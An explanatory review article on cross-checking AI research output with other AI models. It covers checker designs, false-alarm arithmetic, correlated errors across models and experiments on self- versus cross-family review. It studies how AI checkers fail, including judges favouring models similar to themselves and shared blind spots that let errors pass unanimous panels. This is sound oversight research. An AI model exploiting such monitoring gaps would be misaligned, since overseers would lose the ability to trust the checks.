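# Using one AI model to check another in research and fact-checking: what the evidence supports

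## What it means for one AI system to check another

In cross-checking, one AI model examines what another has written and reports which parts are wrong. For example, a user might ask a research agent, a language model that searches the web and writes up what it finds, for a report. The agent returns ten pages with 40 claims, each linked to a source. Opening every link would take an afternoon, so the user gives the report to a second model and asks which claims are wrong. The second model lists six. How useful that list is depends on which model produced it, what information that model had access to, and how many errors the report contained.

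Forty claims is, if anything, a low count. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) gives a median of 74 to 78 in-text citations per report for one academic research assistant. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues had 14 models write cited reports and compared each claim with the page it cited. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 94% of links worked and over 80% of the pages were on topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39 to 77% of cases, depending on the model. At those rates, a 40-claim report would contain about 9 to 24 claims that its sources don't support. Some of those claims may still be true, since a claim also failed the test if the source didn't mention it. A language model did the grading, after people had calibrated it on 50 to 100 of its judgments, so these figures also come from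 one AI system checking another.

### Who checks, and how the verdict comes about

The generator is the system that wrote the report, and the checker is the system that examines it. In a self-check, they are the same model. In a same-family check, they are related models, usually different sizes from the same developer. In a cross-family check, they are from different families. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) used this division in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* to compare 37 models as checkers of one another's answers. The boundary between families is partly a matter of convention. The study counted a base model (one that has only learned to predict text) and its post-trained version as two families, whereas in everyday use "cross-family" suggests models from two companies.

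In a panel vote, several models give their answers or verdicts separately, and the majority decides. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) contrasts a vote among independently trained models with the older method of sampling one model many times and taking its most common answer. The share of the panel that chose the winning answer can also be used to measure confidence, so a split panel is a reason to abstain.

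In a mutual-revision debate, the models read each other's work. The prompts in *When Debate Helps* (2026) have each model answer the question alone, then read the other models' answers, write a short note on the agreement or disagreement that matters most for correctness, and give a final answer. The models vote, and a judge model decides only if the vote is tied.

In judged debate, two models argue opposite sides and a judge, human or AI, decides between them. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the judge. According to Quanta Magazine, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued in a 2019 essay that AI researchers needed to learn more about how people decide what is true or false. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an intermediate form, in which the checker may accept an answer, reject it, or challenge the single most doubtful step.

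The word "debate" describes how a verdict is reached, but doesn't specify which models do the checking. *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) points out that the agents in a debate are typically copies of one underlying model, and calls this "self-critique with theatrics".

Commercial products mix these forms. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Copilot blog, describes two modes of the company's research agent. In Critique, one model drafts a report and a second reviews it and produces an improved version, with models from Anthropic and OpenAI among those in use. In Council, an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model write separate reports, and a judge model summarises where they agree and diverge. Critique's improved report may well be what the customer wants, but it is much harder to score than a list of alleged errors.

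### What the checker can see

A checker may receive only the output, or also the original request, the sources, or the generator's reasoning. Each addition changes which errors the checker can find.

A checker needs to see the user's request to catch omissions and departures from instructions. If a user asked for studies from the past five years and the report relies on one from 2009, a checker that never saw the request can't tell that this is an error. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026) tested the effect of giving a reviewer the drafting conversation, using 47 software design documents with planted errors. A fresh reviewer with both the document and the conversation found 94.8% of the agreed decisions that the document had left out, compared with 62.4% for the same model with the document alone. Where the document contradicted a requirement stated only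 in the conversation, the reviewer caught 98.3% of the contradictions with the conversation and 0.2% without it. The 0.2% is low by construction, because Farrag kept only contradictions that earlier document-only readers had missed. The conversation made no real difference for errors visible in the document itself.

Giving the checker the generator's reasoning is less clearly helpful. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that a rebuttal with more reasoning persuades a model more often, whether or not the reasoning is correct. *Models should verify each other*, a UT Austin lecture on AI-written code, warns that the author's diagnosis anchors whoever re-checks the work, and recommends a fresh reviewer that sees the change and the code but not the author's transcript. The critic in the *AutoResearch* (2026) research system likewise gets the hypothesis, the plan, the experimental record and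 the criteria, but none of the producer's reasoning.

How much a fresh session helps is less clear than this advice suggests. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text and had one model review them under different conditions. Each condition was scored on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were right. A fresh session that saw only the output scored 28.6%, against 21.7% for a second review in the session that had produced the work. But a single review in that original session scored 27.1%, which is not significantly different from the fresh session's score. Song had first reported a clear advantage over the single review too, but withdrew that claim after excluding a run whose records proved unreliable when inspected. Farrag's result also suggests that a conversation does little harm when it records what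 people agreed on. The harm probably comes from the generator's argument for its own answer.

Access to the sources matters most when an AI checks cited claims, because without them it can only compare a claim with what it learned in training. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors in recent papers, including misreported citations. In astrophysics papers, a system required to fetch and read the cited papers found 46.7% of the citation errors, and no other system found more than 26.7%. One of the other systems could also fetch the cited papers but never did. The advantage disappeared in machine learning papers, apparently because the models had already learned that literature in training. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* also points to a curated database of evidence as the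 most promising aid for automated fact-checking.

### Detection, false acceptance and false alarm

A checker's detection rate is the share of real errors it finds. A false acceptance occurs when the checker passes something wrong, so a checker that detects 60% of errors falsely accepts the other 40%. A false alarm occurs when the checker flags something correct.

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 claims, of which 800 are correct, and a checker accepts 95% of the correct claims and 40% of the wrong ones. The checker then accepts 760 correct claims and 80 wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted claims raises accuracy from 80% to 90.5% (760 out of 840) but discards 40 correct claims. If the checker accepted only 10% of the wrong claims, 20 would get through and accuracy would be 97.4% (760 out of 780). Lu and colleagues call this improvement "verifier gain", which is the accuracy of the claims the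 checker accepts minus the accuracy of the generator.

Suppose the first checker, unchanged, reviews 1,000 claims from a better generator that is right 98% of the time. It flags 49 of the 980 right claims and 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so only 12 of its 61 flags, about one in five, mark a real error.

| | Generator 80% right, checker accepts 40% of errors | Generator 80% right, checker accepts 10% of errors | Generator 98% right, checker accepts 40% of errors |
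|---|---|---|---|
| Right claims accepted / flagged | 760 / 40 | 760 / 40 | 931 / 49 |
| Wrong claims accepted / flagged | 80 / 120 | 20 / 180 | 8 / 12 |
| Accepted claims that are right | 90.5% | 97.4% | 99.1% |
| Flags that mark a real error | 75% | 82% | 20% |

Better detection would not change the last column much. If a checker caught 18 of the 20 errors with the same 49 false alarms, nearly three in four of its flags would still be wrong. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% of correct claims would leave about ten false alarms alongside 12 real errors. As generators improve, the false-alarm rate therefore increasingly determines whether following up the flags is practical.

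When errors are rare, most of a checker's flags can be wrong, as happens with invented references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested checkers on more than 2,500 real and fabricated bibliography entries, then projected the results to a conference where about 2% of references are fake. The independent checker with the most reliable flags caught 48% of the fakes and flagged 5% of the genuine entries, so only about 16% of its flags would be right. Another caught 91% of the fakes but flagged 15% of the genuine entries, so by the same calculation about 11% of its flags would be right. Flags are more reliable where errors are common. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) ran a GPT-5 checker on published AI papers, and human experts confirmed 263 of 316 flags, or 83.2%. Those flags came from papers in which the checker had already found something potentially serious,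 so the figure may slightly overstate how often its flags are right.

The original papers use "false positive" in different ways. Lu and colleagues use it for a wrong answer that the checker accepts, and Kim and colleagues for a genuine reference that the checker flags. Zubeldia and colleagues also count mistaken flags, but calculate the rate as a share of all flags rather than of all correct items. The checker in the table's first column would have a "false-positive rate" of 40%, 5% or 25%, respectively.

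### The proposal and the evidence that bears on it

The proposal is a monitored pilot in which AI systems from different developers check each other's research and fact-checking. People keep records of what each system wrote and flagged, and audit a sample to find out how often the checks were right. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, already keeps some records of this kind on chatbots. Its reporters ask several models a neutral question about each claim they are investigating, shortly before publishing their own article, and assess the answers. In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors.

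Informal cross-checking without any such records is common. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* reports a survey by the research company GWI in which 36% of UK business leaders said they cross-check AI output with a different AI tool.

The case for using AI checkers starts with the growing volume of papers. Bianchi and colleagues report that submissions to one AI conference rose from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that the labour of writing a plausible paper used to act as a rough filter, and that AI has removed this labour without reducing the work of verification by as much. AI checkers are fast. Farrag's single reviewer took under two minutes per document, and Bianchi and colleagues ran theirs on 2,500 papers. But Ma doubts that better models will be enough, because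 stronger generators also increase the number of papers, and checking each one still takes resources.

Speed and cost are equally good reasons to have a model check itself. The reason to use a different developer's model is that different training should leave different blind spots, and some evidence supports this. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30, but all of them together found 93. Combining the systems' findings also combines their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

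The main doubt is that models share errors. They learn from overlapping text, so the checker may accept a false claim for the same reason the generator produced it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine model judges that was worth about two independent votes. In the worked example, shared errors raise the false acceptance rate, and they can do so for one pair of models but not another. A checker that accepts 10% of one generator's mistakes could accept 40% of those made by a generator more closely related to it. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence. MIDAS's *Checking AI Output*, a guide for researchers, treats disagreement as a reason to investigate and agreement as "modest additional confidence" that does not replace reading the source.

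Theory, together with measurements of how often models fail on the same items, can show how much another checker could add at best. Experiments with known answers can directly measure detection and false acceptance, as well as false alarms if the test includes correct material. However, planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones people and models make unprompted. Having experts examine a checker's flags on real papers avoids that problem and shows how many flags are right, but not how many errors the checker missed.

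Debate experiments can show whether an exchange between models improves the final answer. They can also show whether it removes disagreement that could have signaled an error. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), every wrong decision was unanimous by the third round.

Pilots and deployed products let researchers study AI tools on real work with real users, but usually without an answer key. eLife's *Exploring AI's potential for improving research engagement* describes a small pilot in which authors could opt in to a tool that breaks papers into their core claims. Logs from such settings can reveal things that a laboratory test would miss. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that the reviewer was properly separate from the earlier conversation in only a little over half of the recorded calls. But the study could not establish how many of the reviewer's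 findings were real defects, or how many defects the reviewer missed. Getting those numbers requires people to examine a sample of the work themselves, including parts the checker accepted.

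## Theory and measurement of errors that models share

Adding a checker helps only if it catches errors that the others miss. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if human voters are each right more often than not, and err independently, a larger panel has a more reliable majority, whose accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. If three checkers err independently and each judges a claim correctly 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Five such checkers reach 94.2%, and nine reach 98.0%.

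Majority voting lowers accuracy when independent checkers are each right less than half the time. If three such checkers are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right 35.2% of the time. A model can be 80% accurate overall and still be right well below half the time on one kind of claim, such as popular misconceptions, and voting would make accuracy on those claims worse.

The theorem also depends on independence, meaning that a checker is no more or less likely to miss an error because another checker missed it. If two independent checkers each miss 20% of errors, 4% of errors get past both. More generally, if each misses a share p of errors and their misses have correlation r (0 for independent misses, 1 for identical ones), the share that gets past both is p² + r × p(1 − p). With p = 0.2 and r = 0.5, that is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. Adding the second checker then raises the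 detection rate from 80% to 88%, rather than to the 96% expected under independence. The second checker misses 60% of the errors that got past the first, compared with 20% of all errors.

For a larger panel of n checkers whose errors have an average correlation of r, the number of effective votes is n / (1 + (n − 1)r). This is the number of independent voters whose average would have the same variance as the panel's. The formula comes from survey statistics. Averaging n independent votes divides the variance by n, and correlation multiplies the result by 1 + (n − 1)r. Nine checkers at r = 0.45 give 9 / 4.6, or about two effective votes. As n grows, the number approaches 1/r, so at that correlation even a thousand checkers are equivalent to fewer than 2.3 independent ones.

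### Independently written programs

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a system runs all the versions and takes the majority output. The reliability calculations assumed that programs written independently would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with a reference program's.

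Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs (a figure derived from the study's test statistic), but they did so on 1,255. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, as each shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required.

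About half of the faults turned up in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that compilers and testing may remove the slips peculiar to one programmer but leave the common misconceptions. If something similar happens when a model revises its own report, a disproportionate share of the remaining errors would be ones that a second model is also prone to miss.

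The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that multiple versions are useless. Proponents of using multiple versions criticized the work anyway, which prompted *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In a later analysis of the faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce correlated failures.

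Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents writing in three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed the entry test. Two or more failed on the same input in 429 of a million cases, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

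Voting still reduced failures, from a mean of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times; no group of three failed more than 419 times. The share that failed at least once fell less, from 44% of single programs to 32% of groups of three. A vote removes mistakes that only one program makes, but not those that two of the three share.

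### A floor that more models cannot lower

Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, ask what agreement among AI agents could establish if data were unlimited. Their Theorem 1 covers agents that share a representation, which is roughly everything about a claim that the models' common training lets them detect.

Let Y be 1 if a claim is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let Z be the shared representation of the claim and O the outputs of all k models. The assumption is that O and Y are independent given Z, so the outputs track the truth only through Z. Some rule, such as a majority vote, turns O into a verdict A. Write η(z) for the probability that a claim is right when Z = z. Then, for every k and every rule,

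P(A ≠ Y) ≥ E min{η(Z), 1 − η(Z)},

where E is the average over claims. The proof takes a few lines. Among claims with the same z, the verdict carries no further information about the truth. If the rule accepts such a claim with probability g, it is right with probability gη + (1 − g)(1 − η), which can't exceed the larger of η and 1 − η. Its error is therefore at least the smaller of the two, and averaging over z gives the floor.

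Suppose the only information the models have about a claim is whether it sounds standard or surprising. Half the claims sound standard, and 90% of these are right, compared with 30% of the surprising ones. The best possible rule is to accept the standard-sounding claims and reject the surprising ones. This rule is wrong on 10% of the standard-sounding claims and 30% of the surprising ones, or 20% overall. Combining a hundred such models cannot lower that error rate, because they all have the same information.

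The other half of the theorem limits what an observer can learn from the outputs, because their distribution depends on Z but not on η. Suppose that only 10% of the standard-sounding claims and 70% of the surprising ones were right. The models would produce the same outputs, with the same unanimous verdicts, but the rule's accuracy would fall from 80% to 20%. In general, if the rule accepts a claim with Z = z with probability g(z), its accuracy could lie anywhere between E min{g(Z), 1 − g(Z)} and E max{g(Z), 1 − g(Z)}. If Z fully determines the verdict, that range runs from 0 to 1.

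So we cannot use any statistic computed from the outputs alone to distinguish a right consensus from a wrong one. Methods that estimate each model's error rate from patterns of agreement, without an answer key, can at best recover error rates relative to Z. We cannot check from the outputs whether Z matches the truth.

The theorem doesn't establish how high the floor is for real models. If Z determines the answer to every question, the floor is zero. The floor also holds only if Z stays fixed as models are added, and a model with different training might add information to Z. Determining the actual error rate requires outside judgments. Chang and Zhang also derive what can be learned from the overlap between the agents' finds and from an audit of unflagged items.

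### How often models choose the same wrong answer

The largest measurements come from multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same option about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

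The overlap was larger for models from the same company, for models with the same base architecture, and for accurate models whatever their origin. On HELM, a shared developer added about 2 percentage points to the overlap, while raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation added 5 to 6. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions they both missed.

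Chance is too low a baseline for how often two models give the same wrong answer, because wrong options are rarely equally plausible. Two people who had never met would also tend to choose the same one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead estimates, from the remaining models, how often wrong answers to each question coincide, and uses that as the baseline for the pair. This adjustment matters for studying why models err alike, but a user who reads agreement as confirmation is misled just as much when the shared error comes from a plausible wrong option as when it comes from shared training data.

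Two models agree on a wrong answer when both are wrong and both give the same wrong answer. Suppose each model is right on 80% of four-option questions. If they err independently and pick wrong options at random, they agree on the right answer 64% of the time and on a wrong one 1.3% of the time, so an agreed answer is right 98% of the time. Now suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.5 and, when both are wrong, they pick the same wrong option 60% of the time, as in HELM. They then agree more often, on the right answer 72% of the time and on a wrong one 7.2% of the time, but an agreed answer is right only 91% of the time.

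*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of similarity between models that corrects for accuracy. Raw agreement is misleading because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. The measure is κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp). The observed agreement, c_obs, is the probability that the two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities each model assigns to the options and averaged over questions. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. For the pair in the example, counting only the chosen options, c_obs is 0.792 and c_exp is 0.653, so κ is 0.40.

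Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge free-text answers from a range of other models, without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after controlling for the judged models' actual accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B 67% correct, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues don't claim that similarity causes the higher marks. Across 130 models, they also found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

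Kim, Garg and colleagues show one way such favouritism can arise. They used the answers of one model, the judge, as the key for grading others. When the judge and the graded model made the same mistake, the judge marked it correct (a false acceptance). When only the judge was wrong, it marked a correct answer as an error (a false alarm). As a result, judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones.

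### How many votes a panel is worth

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-votes formula to nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 effective votes. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the count to 1.94. The count was 2.35 and 2.48 on two other sentence tasks, and 1.99 on a task of choosing the better of two chatbot responses.

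The panel scored 72.0% on the main task. Its best member scored 71.8%, and the prediction for independent voters with the same individual error patterns was about 94%. On the two other sentence tasks, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine members agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with most of the annotators. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, so some of the apparent shared error may be defensible minority readings. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel of models was still worth only 2.67 votes. A rough estimate that treats ten annotators as interchangeable puts human panels at 4.0 to 5.8 votes.

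Newer models are more accurate, and their remaining errors overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs. Their error correlation was 0.56, so the three judges were equivalent to 1.41 independent votes, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, a correlation of 0.56 means one shares about 60% of the other's mistakes, and a cross-check would still expose the remaining 40%.

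Errors in the answer key could inflate these correlations, especially for good judges. If 3% of the labels were wrong, two judges with independent error rates of 5% would appear to have a correlation of about 0.33, because both would be marked wrong when they answered the mislabelled items correctly. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed their estimate, but they tested this on weaker judges, which make many more mistakes. There is some evidence that the problem is real. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found seven questions on a popular test for which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" option. For six of the seven, the key was mistaken or more than one option was right.

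People who propose using models from different developers assume that these models share fewer errors than models from the same developer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) provides another comparison, based on 15 models' answers to standard test questions.

| Task | Error correlation, same family or company | Error correlation, different families or companies |
|---|---|---|
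| Kohli: relations between sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues: better of two responses, frontier models | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Chen: mix of easier tests | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen: harder test (MMLU-Pro) | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The differences are small, and one is the reverse of what would be expected. In Kohli's study, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chen found a much higher correlation between repeated samples from one model (0.80) than between different models of similar accuracy (0.42). Voting among three different models beat voting among three samples of the best one by 2.7 points on average, although the advantage was smaller and not statistically significant on a mathematics test. Using a different model therefore seems to provide most of the available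 independence, and choosing one from a different developer seems to add little.

How much two models' errors overlap depends more on their capability than on which company made them. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the average error correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) was only 0.07. Six frontier models were equivalent to 1.88 independent votes, and adding five small models raised that to 3.83. But the small models were wrong far more often, and the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a set of safety judgments, where the frontier models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel did better, by 71.3% to 68.0%. A checker's independence is therefore useful only if the checker is also reasonably good at the task.

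### Votes, best members and questions that every model misses

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The models also clustered by ability rather than by vendor. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were more similar to Gemini's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

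Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's weak result to correlated errors. Correlation does matter, since 15 independent voters with the same average accuracy, about 75%, would have scored around 98%. But the vote also gave equal weight to models that scored as low as 57.7%. It still beat the average model by ten points, and nobody can identify the best model without an answer key.

The 98.4% can't show that the models collectively knew the law, because with four options per question, 15 models guessing independently at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. Of the few questions that all or nearly all the models missed, some referred to a document that the models had not received, one depended on a recent court ruling, and one had a faulty answer option.

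Chen studied β, the share of questions on which every model is wrong. Any procedure that chooses one of the models' answers, whether by vote or by sending each question to the most suitable model, has an accuracy of at most 1 − β. Chen also proves that with three or more models, pairwise correlations can't determine β. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and any two are both wrong on a quarter, as they would be if their errors were independent. In one case, exactly two models are wrong on three quarters of the questions and none on the rest. Some model is then always right, so β is 0, but the majority is right only 25% of the time. In another case, exactly one model is wrong on three quarters of the questions and all three are wrong on the rest, so β is 25% and the majority is right 75% of the time. The effective-votes formula gives three votes in both cases.

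The formula can mislead with real models too. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on selected items so that a subgroup of judges failed together. As the majority became less reliable, the measured correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the apparent number of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

To measure β directly, Chen gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted only 2.3%. On 63 hard programming problems, all 18 models tested failed on five. These counts are small, so the rates could easily differ on another set of problems. The best single model scored 83.6% in mathematics, while choosing the right model for each question would have scored 94.8%. On a different set of questions, software that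 Chen trained to make that choice gained almost nothing.

Open-ended answers can also make voting more accurate. According to *LLMs as a Jury*, when models' errors are only weakly correlated, the wrong votes are split among different answers, so the right answer can win with less than half the votes. The models' shared blind spots still set a minimum error rate, which has to be measured separately for each subject.

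### What multiple-choice tests cannot show about a checker

A multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options. Chen tested how much this matters by removing the options from 79 graduate-level science questions. With the options, the models never all missed the same question. Without them, all the models missed the same ten questions (12.7%), and mean accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. The subject matter was identical, so the options had been hiding these shared failures, probably in part because with enough models at least one will guess right. A panel of five language models graded the free-text answers, so the grading may also contain shared errors.

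The Colombian benchmark shows a similar gap. The same 15 models answered 737 questions in free text, and none scored above 0.451 for factual correctness, compared with a top score of 0.905 on the closed questions. The two scales measure different things, so the drop does not reflect lost accuracy alone. The models ranked in nearly the same order in both formats. Multiple-choice results may therefore help researchers choose a model as a checker without reliably predicting how many errors it will miss.

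A more basic difference is that a model taking a test answers without seeing another model's answer, whereas a checker starts from a finished one. The checker may reject a wrong answer without knowing the right one, for instance because two figures in the text contradict each other. Chen's ceiling doesn't apply to such a checker, since it isn't choosing among proposed answers. But a checker that would have answered correctly by itself may accept a fluent argument for the wrong conclusion. Test scores include neither effect, so error correlations from such tests could overstate or understate how often a checker passes the generator's mistakes.

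The judging experiments come closer to real checking, because in them a model assesses text that another model wrote. But choosing the better of two responses is easier than deciding whether a single report contains an error, since comparing the responses can reveal the error. These tests also don't measure whether a checker notices that something has been left out, or that a quotation doesn't appear in its source.

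The Colombian benchmark also deliberately gave the models no internet access or other tools, so it measured only what they had learned in training. A checker that opens the cited source or runs the code can get information about the truth that does not come through the shared representation, and Chang and Zhang's floor then no longer applies in the same form.

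## Experiments with a single checker and known answers

When researchers know which answers are right, they can have different models check the same answers and see whether another model checks them more accurately than the model that generated them.

### Self-checks, same-family checks and cross-family checks compared

Lu and colleagues made this comparison with 37 open-weight models on nine benchmarks. Three were synthetic: Sudoku, 3SAT (finding values that make a logical formula true) and matrix multiplication. Two covered school and competition mathematics, and four tested common sense and factual knowledge. The checker received a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned step by step, and ended with "correct" or "incorrect". Most of the comparisons used 21 post-trained models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families.

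Each pairing received a score for verifier gain, the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the generator's. This number also predicts what happens when a generator keeps producing new answers until the checker accepts one. Suppose each attempt is right with probability a, and the checker accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. An attempt is then both right and accepted with probability at, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − a)f. A rejected attempt leaves the odds for the next one unchanged, so the answer that finally gets through is right with probability

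at / (at + (1 − a)f).

That is also the accuracy of the accepted answers in a single round of checking, so one round is enough to estimate the benefit of many rounds. Lu and colleagues tested the prediction on all 144 pairings of 12 smaller models, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. Verifier gain tracked the real improvement, more closely with ten attempts than with three.

Self-checks produced the smallest gains, same-family checks slightly larger ones, and cross-family checks the largest. Differences in how often checkers accepted wrong answers help explain this. Models that were better at solving problems accepted wrong answers from themselves or their own family more often, and those from other families slightly less often. Across 108 cross-family pairs, the more alike the two models' written solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted and the smaller the gain.

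Part of the cross-family advantage may come from the generators rather than the checkers, because verifier gain is larger when the generator makes more mistakes. If a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, accuracy among the accepted answers is 10.5 points higher than the generator's own accuracy when the generator is right 80% of the time, and 20.4 points higher when it is right half the time. When a strong model checks other families, many of the generators are weaker than it is. Its cross-family gain would therefore exceed its self-check gain even if it accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates for every generator. Weaker models' mistakes may also be easier to spot. The direction of the result is plausible, but its size doesn't measure the effect of family alone.

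Self-checks added almost nothing for the strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving problems. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Post-training on reasoning seems to be part of the reason self-checks add so little. In both Qwen families, it made the models better at solving problems and more useful for checking other families' answers, but it also made them accept their own wrong answers more often.

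Checking helped most on mathematics and logic problems. For example, a person can confirm that a completed Sudoku grid is valid without being able to solve the puzzle. Gains were smaller on the knowledge tests because checking a fact from memory, such as the date of a treaty, requires knowing the same fact needed to generate the answer. Most claims in a research report are more like the questions on those tests than like Sudoku.

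None of the models had more than 72 billion parameters, and the answers were short enough to mark automatically. The experiments did not test whether the same ordering holds for today's frontier models checking ten-page reports.

### A second review by the same model or a different one

A long document can contain several errors, and its checker has to locate them rather than give one verdict. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) reused the 30 artifacts and 150 planted errors from *Cross-Context Review* and added checkers from other developers. The artifacts were ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean and all written by Claude Opus 4.6. According to the run logs, Claude also planted the errors. Claude reviewed the artifacts under four conditions, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash each reviewed them with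 and without the original request. Every artifact was reviewed three times in each of the ten conditions, for a total of 900 sessions.

No outside checker, used alone, differed significantly from Claude in a fresh session. On the score that combines errors found with correct flags, GPT-5.4 reached 32.3%, fresh Claude 28.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 24.0%. Pairing reviews gave a clearer result. In each pair below, the checker saw only the artifact.

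| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4, leaving out one artifact with a failed session | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, on the same 145 errors | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair outperformed two Claude reviews by 14 points, a statistically significant difference (95% interval 6.7 to 22.0). It outperformed two GPT-5.4 reviews by 4.1 points, a difference that could easily be chance (−2.1 to 10.3).

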